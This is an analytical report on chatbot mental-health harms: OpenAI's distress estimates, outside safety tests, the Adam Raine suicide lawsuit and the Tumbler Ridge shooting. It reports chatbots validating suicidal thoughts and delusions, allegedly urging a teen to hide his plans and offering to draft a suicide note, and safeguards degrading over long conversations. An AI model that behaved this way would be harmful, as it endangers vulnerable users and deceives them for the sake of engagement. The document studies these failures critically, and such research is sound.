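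The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did. In the automated tests, the suicide score rose from 77% to 91%, which means failures fell by 61%, while the clinicians saw a 52% fall. The gap was much larger for psychosis and mania, where failures fell by 89% in the automated tests and 39% in the clinicians' assessments. The automated tests used an earlier GPT-5 as the baseline and the clinicians used GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. The clinicians also used their own judgment, while the automated grader applied OpenAI's guide.

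Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, but some agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each marked half of all responses as undesired at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74%, the middle of the reported range, would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each marked only a fifth as undesired at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only slightly better than chance. OpenAI called the reliability "fair". A test score of 91% measures agreement with OpenAI's guide, on questions where experienced clinicians often disagree about the right response.

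Scores from different tests cannot be combined into a trend either. In October 2025 OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations had improved by 50%. A score already above 95% could not rise by half, so the later test, which used conversations where the danger became clear only gradually, must have been harder.

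### Whether the chatbot causes the distress

The October estimates count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been in distress anyway. Someone who was already planning suicide before telling the chatbot is counted the same way as someone the chatbot encouraged. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, could not exist without the product, but it does not by itself show that a person has been harmed.

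OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, so it can't be compared directly with surveys of suicidal thinking in the general population, which often ask about the past year. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of adults have suicidal thoughts at some point in a year. The weekly rate would be about 0.1% if each of them had the thoughts in only one week, 0.38% if the average was four weeks, and 5% if all of them had the thoughts every week. In the four-week case, if two in five of the people having suicidal thoughts in a given week told ChatGPT, about 0.15% of users would do so each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

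Comparing 0.15% with 5% also doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because OpenAI counts only people who reveal a plan or intent in writing, a narrower group than people with suicidal thoughts. Its figure is for a single week. Over a year, the total could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if different people appeared each week. The higher total would be nearly 8% of an audience of 800 million.

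OpenAI points out that distress exists in all societies and that a growing audience will include more people in distress. That is true, but it does not show that ChatGPT has no effect. A chatbot could make some people worse and help others, in which case the share of users in distress might barely change.

To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers need to compare similar people who use different versions of it, or compare users with similar non-users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced a month-long randomized trial of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. A randomized trial is the best design for measuring effects, but this one's finding about heavy users was only a correlation. The trial was also far too small to detect effects on rare outcomes. At a rate of 0.15%, only one or two participants would show signs of suicidal planning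 in any given week.

If a chatbot raised that rate by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.18%, 240,000 more people a week would be affected among 800 million users. A trial would need about 290,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. Few outside researchers could run such a trial, but OpenAI already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different users. Deliberately giving vulnerable people a worse model would be unethical, but when OpenAI releases a safer model to some users before others, it could compare the two groups.

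Even this comparison would be limited if it relied on what people write to ChatGPT. A warmer chatbot may lead more people to reveal thoughts they already had, which would raise the measured rate without making anyone more distressed. Researchers would need to follow people outside the chat, through surveys or health records.

### How other chatbots respond to a crisis

Outsiders can test a chatbot's responses without access to its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, was much harsher, rating ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 after more than 4,000 prompts.

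*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organization FAR.AI. The researchers tested six products, including the companionship apps Character.AI and Replika. They used three characters on Character.AI, for a total of eight configurations.

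The researchers created six fictional people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. A language model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns, ten for each combination. A second language model, GPT-5.4, then marked harmful behaviors in the chatbots' replies, such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact or helping with a plan.

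| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok recognized the danger in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to an explicit plan, its rate of harm rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. Even the two safest products showed at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of their conversations.

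The large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the order at the bottom of the table is uncertain. Each configuration had 120 conversations, so the difference between 16.7% and 10% is 20 conversations versus 12, which could easily be luck. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also an OpenAI model grading another OpenAI model. Six outside experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior, but this was separate from the automated ratings and does not show that GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may be biased and that simulated users only approximate real ones.

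The percentages apply only to simulated people in a suicidal crisis, all written for a Singaporean setting, and to the products available in mid-2026, so they cannot be multiplied by each app's number of users. Still, the test makes it risky to assume that OpenAI's results describe chatbots in general.

### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. It looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values.

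To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The system then grouped similar cases and summarized them, and the researchers studied the summaries instead of the conversations. In one group, Claude had repeatedly confirmed people's belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them with little or no change.

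About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, according to Anthropic's summary. The rate was one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculated that if the rate for distorted beliefs applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

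The first of these rates, 0.076% of conversations, is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a given week, whereas Anthropic counted conversations, mainly according to how Claude behaved. If each user had ten conversations a week, and no user had more than one severe conversation, Anthropic's rate would mean that 0.76% of users were affected. Claude's users also differ from ChatGPT's. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the risk was very low. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind.

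The researchers checked the model's ratings against human labels and found that over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since random guesses would be within one level of random labels about 63% of the time. Cases of moderate potential for distorted beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model had mistakenly rated just a few percent of the moderate cases as severe, the severe count would be noticeably too high.

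Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, which is consistent with what OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o about the limits of such ratings. When people appeared to have acted on Claude's words or judgments, approval fell below average, and some wrote that they regretted the messages they had sent. But people who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favorably, so ratings are least useful as a warning for people who have lost touch with reality.

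The study shows that these patterns occur in ordinary use and gives a rough idea of how often. It cannot show how many people came to harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and knew almost nothing about what happened afterward. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and they consider this a likely minimum. They found that moderate and severe cases had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users had chosen to rate, so a change in who sends ratings could produce the same trend.

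### People who reported harm

Researchers have to ask users or their families to learn what happens outside the chat. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports that people submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report.

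Of the reports, 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. More than half of all reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide. About a third of the people had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but only 6% had a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

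People sent these reports because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, so the 55% rate of delusions does not apply to chatbot users in general. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the reports, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. Morrin and colleagues could not verify diagnoses or read complete medical histories, and they rule out conclusions about prevalence or cause.

Among the 86 reports with a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025, a period that began with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across conversations. This timing is a reason to study the period more closely, but it does not show that the update caused the harm. The number of chatbot users was also growing quickly, and the Human Line Project began collecting these reports in August, when people would have remembered recent events best.

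The reports are more useful for showing what other methods may miss. Relatives and friends described loss of insight more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. They may have reported more severe cases, or people in a delusion may often not recognize it. If the second explanation is right, surveys that ask only users will undercount this kind of harm. Among reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months, so a 20-turn safety test may also miss how the problem develops.

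### Whether the risk per conversation is falling

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in how dangerous each use is. Their method requires a precise question, an estimate of harm and an estimate of exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. They call a trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both rise.

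The case study estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. It applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to the estimated number of users across all chatbots for every week of 2024 and 2025, which gave about four million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in an estimated 2.4 million of these in 2024 and four million in 2025. By these estimates, total harm grew by about two thirds, while the share of these conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. The study classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

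Mengesha and colleagues used failure rates from OpenAI's tests, assuming that chatbots gave undesired responses 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Because the tests were deliberately hard, an estimate of four million harmful responses in real use in 2025 is probably much too high. If the real failure rate was a tenth of the test rate, the total would be 400,000.

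The downward trend is more robust, since it would hold if real failures had fallen in proportion to test failures. But it is not independent evidence of improvement. The calculation keeps the share of users in distress constant, so the entire fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's own scores. It also applies those scores to rival chatbots, which is doubtful given the gaps Liao and colleagues found.

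News-based counts have the opposite problem. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was based on OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts, so the company's decision to publish an estimate made recorded harm appear to jump. When the researchers removed duplicates and general reports from a second database, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

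### What outside verification would require

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring harms this private requires prevalence surveys and data from the companies. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. OpenAI defined the conditions, built the detection system, chose the test conversations and published the results. It also had an interest in showing that problems were rare and improving. It still deserves credit for publishing the estimates. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

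An outside audit could begin by having independent clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations. This would estimate the system's precision to within about three percentage points, not counting error from disagreements among the clinicians. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among hundreds of millions of other users. If the true rate was 0.15% and the system caught 90% of cases, auditors who checked 100,000 unflagged users would find only about 15 missed cases. They could save work by sampling more heavily from conversations that had almost triggered a flag.

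Such an audit would expose intimate conversations to strangers. Anthropic's method reduces this problem by having a model summarize the conversations, but outsiders then have to trust the company's model to classify them correctly. Auditors could instead review conversations inside the company's systems, with identifying details removed, and publish only error rates.

Repeated audits would also let readers interpret changes in the estimates over time. OpenAI warned that its estimates may change significantly as its definitions and methods develop, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. A better classifier could detect more people in distress and make the rate appear to rise. To separate that effect from a real change, OpenAI would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publish both results.

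## The death of Adam Raine and the duty to act on warning signs about a user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that the company's automated systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has decided who is right. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users are in distress, but the main question in this case is what the company owes an individual user once its software detects signs of danger.

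### The flags and OpenAI's reply

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, a revised version of the family's lawsuit by their lawyers, Edelson PC. By late fall he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and then about suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated these thoughts, gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. By March 2025 he was allegedly using it for nearly four hours a day.

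OpenAI's moderation system estimates the probability that a message or image contains self-harm or other sensitive content. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 with scores above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that he was 16. The last image he uploaded, hours before his mother found him, showed his preparations but scored 0% for self-harm risk.

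Fortune (2025) reported the figure of 377 the day after the Raines sued, before the two sides could have exchanged evidence. The Raines' lawyers present the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But they attribute the score for the last image to the Moderation API, a tool OpenAI offers to outside developers, so they may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If so, the flags show only that OpenAI could have had hundreds of warnings, whereas flags its systems made at the time would mean it did have them.

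In its answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from evading ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm.

Both accounts of the conversations can be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between, and by the Raines' count ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. OpenAI's argument about the terms of use looks weaker. Manufacturers are generally responsible for misuse they could foresee, and OpenAI was testing its models on self-harm requests before Adam died. California law also lets minors cancel most contracts.

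### What the company could have done with the flags

The Raines point out that OpenAI claims its self-harm detection is up to 99.8% accurate. But OpenAI also estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time.

Counting the flags on each account is more informative than judging one message at a time. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 26 messages a week would get a false flag about once every nine months. Adam was allegedly sending more than 300 messages a day by April, a pace that would produce about two false flags a week. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more false flags in one week at that pace would be less than one in a trillion.

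The errors are not fully independent, because a novelist writing about suicide could also collect 20 flags in a week. The count therefore can't show that someone is in danger, but reviewers can use it to choose which accounts to look at. If one in 10,000 of 1.2 billion users crossed the threshold each week, that would be 120,000 accounts. Reading one conversation from each would take 240 reviewers, at 500 conversations per reviewer per week. Reading every flagged conversation in the earlier example would have taken more than 27,000 reviewers.

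The company must then decide how to respond to a user whom reviewers consider to be in danger. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. They say that in May 2024 the company dropped its rule of refusing to discuss self-harm and told the model to provide "a space for users to feel heard and understood", and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025. They describe both changes as attempts to keep people talking. A flat refusal could leave someone alone in a crisis, but continuing the conversation is defensible only if the replies remain safe.

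OpenAI could also have contacted someone outside the chat. When Adam died, ChatGPT had no feature for alerting a parent. In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that went against its safeguards.

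OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests two possible causes. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. When a user mentions suicide early in a conversation, the text closely resembles the short examples used to train the model to respond to a crisis. After hundreds of messages, most of the text is intimate and agreeable, so the model is most likely to continue in that tone. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so it may no longer have access to the early messages that clearly showed the danger.

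Long conversations are riskier even if the model does not get worse as they go on, because they contain more chances to fail. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 2% in a conversation of 20 replies and 63% in one of 1,000.

The Raines' lawyers compare two sets of test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On safety tests involving requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% when each test was a single prompt and 73.5% when the tests ran over several turns. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on isolated prompts, although the company had designed it for long conversations. The multi-turn test may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence of how the model would respond to a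 teenager who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day.

### The legal theories

The Raines rely mainly on three legal theories, including strict product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful, whereas negligence requires carelessness.

| Theory | What the Raines must show | What OpenAI can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Whether ChatGPT is a product |
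| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew about or should have known about | What it knew by April 2025, and whether a warning would have helped |
| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care | Whether it had a duty to protect Adam, and what care was reasonable |

The ordinary user's expectations are central to the Raines' design claim, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post from the University of Minnesota. The family also seeks compensation for its own loss and for harm Adam suffered before he died, and asks the court to order safeguards for minors.

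American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a mental health professional. This rule would be an obstacle to a claim that OpenAI saw the signs and did nothing, so the Raines concentrate on the claim that ChatGPT itself increased the danger to Adam. In that argument, the flags are evidence that OpenAI could have known about the danger and built a safer product.

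The failure-to-warn claim depends partly on when OpenAI knew about the danger and what kind of danger it knew about. In October 2025, six months after Adam's death, the company published its estimate of how many users showed suicidal planning. Its August post said only that it had learned about the weakness in long conversations "over time". In a federal suit over a murder-suicide, Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that the risks a company knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. He let that suit go ahead alongside the California cases without deciding whether OpenAI was liable.

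#### Proving that ChatGPT caused a death

The Raines must show that ChatGPT was probably a substantial factor in Adam's death. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier wrong. OpenAI's statement about his earlier suicidal thoughts supports the argument that he might have died anyway. The Raines can reply that a product can make an existing danger worse, and that ChatGPT's replies became more harmful as Adam's condition worsened.

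Statistics are unlikely to settle whether a chatbot caused a particular death. If researchers found that chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by a fifth, then of every 120 users who died by suicide, 100 would have died anyway. The chance that the chatbot made the difference in any one case would be about 17%. That is far short of "more likely than not", so every family relying on statistics alone would lose, even though there would be many extra deaths across hundreds of millions of users. The transcripts could change this, because they show what the chatbot wrote to one person and how that person responded.

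#### Product, service or speech

Product liability law was written for things like cars and ladders, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability's stricter rules. The families reply that they object to design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Even if OpenAI won this point, the negligence claims could go ahead.

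The best-known ruling on the question came in a suit against Character.AI by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling does not bind California's courts, and its distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot. Memory and constant availability are easy to classify as design, but a tendency to validate users is harder to classify because it results from training yet reaches users only as words.

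OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the Raines can argue that the content is OpenAI's. A broad ruling for OpenAI on speech or Section 230 could end many of these suits before a jury considers what caused the deaths.

### Later suits and the state of the case

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit against them and those of several other families. They did not disclose the terms. Because of the settlement, her case produced no verdict or appeals court ruling that other families could use.

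OpenAI has faced a growing number of suits. In November 2025 lawyers sued on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. An early group of eight cases, including Adam's, involved the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Most were adults, whom protections for minors would not have covered.

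In February 2026, a judge agreed to have 12 of the suits handled together and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Matthew Raine had opposed the move (San Francisco Superior Court order, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits. As of early December 2026, no trial date, settlement or ruling on the merits in the Raine case had become public.

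Coordinating the cases saves the courts from deciding the same questions 33 times, but it can delay the case of a family that sued early. It also lets the plaintiffs seek internal documents together. National Law Review expects the main dispute to be over such evidence, including safety evaluations and records of attempts to make the model misbehave. Those records could show whether the flags on Adam's account existed at the time and whether anyone saw them.

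Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse the company of describing harmful products as safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state that sues over misleading claims can rely on what OpenAI told the public, and may not have to prove what caused any particular death.

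### The safeguards OpenAI added

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised to add as many new safeguards as possible by the end of the year. All of them depend on automated detection, and OpenAI has published little about their error rates.

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to models such as GPT-5-thinking, which reason at length before they answer and, according to the company, apply safety guidelines more consistently. The switch can happen mid-conversation, which could help when the first model has drifted from those guidelines. But the router can miss the signs and leave the person with the ordinary model. It can also switch too readily, so that the chatbot's manner suddenly changes for people who are only sad or writing fiction.

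OpenAI followed with parental controls on September 29. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can change how ChatGPT responds and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. Trained staff review the signs before an alert goes out, which should reduce false alarms but takes time. The larger weakness is that the parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and a teenager can still use ChatGPT without logging in. If one in ten teenagers had a linked account and the system caught 90% of crises on those accounts, parents would be alerted to only 9% of all teenagers' crises.

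Alerting a parent can also do harm when the danger comes from that parent, or when the teenager responds by hiding more. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFE-Teen* that adolescents often avoid telling health professionals about self-harm because they fear their parents will find out.

In January 2026, OpenAI began widely introducing age prediction, which applies protections without a family having to set them up. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as account age, hours of use and stated age, then applies stricter settings to likely minors. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age, for instance with a selfie. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would leave them without the stricter settings. OpenAI could lower that error rate by treating more uncertain cases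 as minors, but if this misclassified even 2% of a billion adults, 20 million people would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

In spring 2026, OpenAI began letting adult users name a trusted contact, such as a friend or relative. The company may notify that person if its systems and then its reviewers find a serious risk of suicide. The alert does not include the conversation. Because the user chooses the contact beforehand, an alert intrudes less than a surprise call to the police. The feature cannot help people who never set it up, who may include the most isolated.

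One of the October 2026 suits concerns a death after most of these measures had started. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his family spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. According to Focal News, his family alleges that he expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, and parents who are not worried have little reason to set up an alert. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT had identified Mathias as a minor or routed his conversations to another model.

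### A test with simulated teenagers

SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, examines how chatbots respond over the course of a conversation with a teenager. The company Vals AI and researchers at Stanford University worked with 12 clinicians, who helped write 106 scenarios on subjects such as suicide, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

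At certain points the researchers copied a conversation and continued it in different ways. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager accepted in one copy and declined in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could see how the teenager's reaction affected the chatbot's later replies. The copying produced 983 versions of the scenarios.

Mock and colleagues ran the versions on 18 chatbots, once with no added instructions and once with instructions stating that the user was a teenager and describing how to keep teenagers safe. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to judge the resulting 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

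| Failure | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions helped every chatbot, but they were much better at preventing behavior they explicitly discouraged than at helping chatbots respond to veiled signs of danger. The rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. This limits what age prediction can achieve, since a chatbot that has been told its user is a teenager may still miss a hint about suicide.

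Chatbots without the instructions also failed more often when teenagers resisted their responses. When a teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 on mental health diagnosis. When a teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points, compared with 1.6 points when the chatbot had the instructions.

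The researchers also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. When a chatbot missed the risk in its reasoning, 66% of replies failed. When it noted the risk but did not plan all the necessary steps, 58% failed. When it planned every step, 14% failed. Some of this gap may arise because some cases are easier both to recognize and to handle. Still, the chatbots gained little from recognizing a danger without fully planning a response, and the Raines make a similar complaint about OpenAI's flags.

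The researchers counted a criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot failed it in any version, so an overall failure rate of 43% does not mean that 43% of conversations went wrong. With about nine versions per scenario, an independent 6% chance of failure in each would produce that rate. The differences between chatbots are more informative. Without the instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

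The simulated teenagers are another source of doubt. Clinicians rated GPT-5.6 Terra's messages "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked them. A real teenager may be less coherent, go silent, or return every night for months, as Adam did. The automated judge matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of comparisons, though most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. Only 58 comparisons addressed the harder question of how good a reply was, and agreement on those was lower.

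Mock and colleagues also tested the models through developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps, so their results do not measure ChatGPT's routing, parental alerts or age prediction. An outside test of those features would need teenage accounts with months of history, linked parent accounts and a way to record which alerts arrived and how quickly.

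## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and when a company should tell the police

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of fewer than 2,500 people in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. The Raine case concerns what a company owes a user who may be in danger, whereas in Tumbler Ridge the danger was to other people, who could not have known what the attacker was writing to ChatGPT.

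### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI flagged the account in June 2025 after the attacker described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, but the attacker later returned to ChatGPT.

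The attacker killed five children aged 12 or 13, a teacher's aide, and a mother and her 11-year-old son, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a web page by Edelson, the law firm that also represents the Raines. She injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). She then took her own life.

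Canadian federal officials met with OpenAI after the shooting, and ministers signaled that the government might act. The company later told the government it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to the blogger arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. Altman apologized in a letter to a local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

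The mother of a wounded 12-year-old sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. On April 29, seven families sued in federal court in California. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI then withdrew from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On September 2, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack filed 30 more suits.

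British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in the same California court on September 21. The analyst Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case there. They want OpenAI to cover public costs such as policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school, but their complaint does not name a sum. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

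### What is known and what is in dispute

Altman confirmed in his letter that OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and did not alert the police. The two sides disagree about what the staff understood at the time and whether the company had a duty to act on it.

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The people who sued on September 2 allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning the shooting and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. No court has tested these claims. The reported staff debate is consistent with the claims, but it doesn't show that reviewers had seen a specific plan or that executives overruled the reviewers.

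OpenAI says the conversations it flagged in June 2025 did not meet its threshold of an imminent threat, according to AI CERTs' *AI Legal Liability Tested in OpenAI Shooting Lawsuits*. AI CERTs also reported that the company contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

In a court filing in December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It wrote that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in the Raine case, these counts do not rule out harmful replies. They may also support the argument that OpenAI should have warned the police, because hundreds of refusals on one account could have been a warning sign. The strength of that sign depends on how many of the refusals concerned violence and how many came before the ban.

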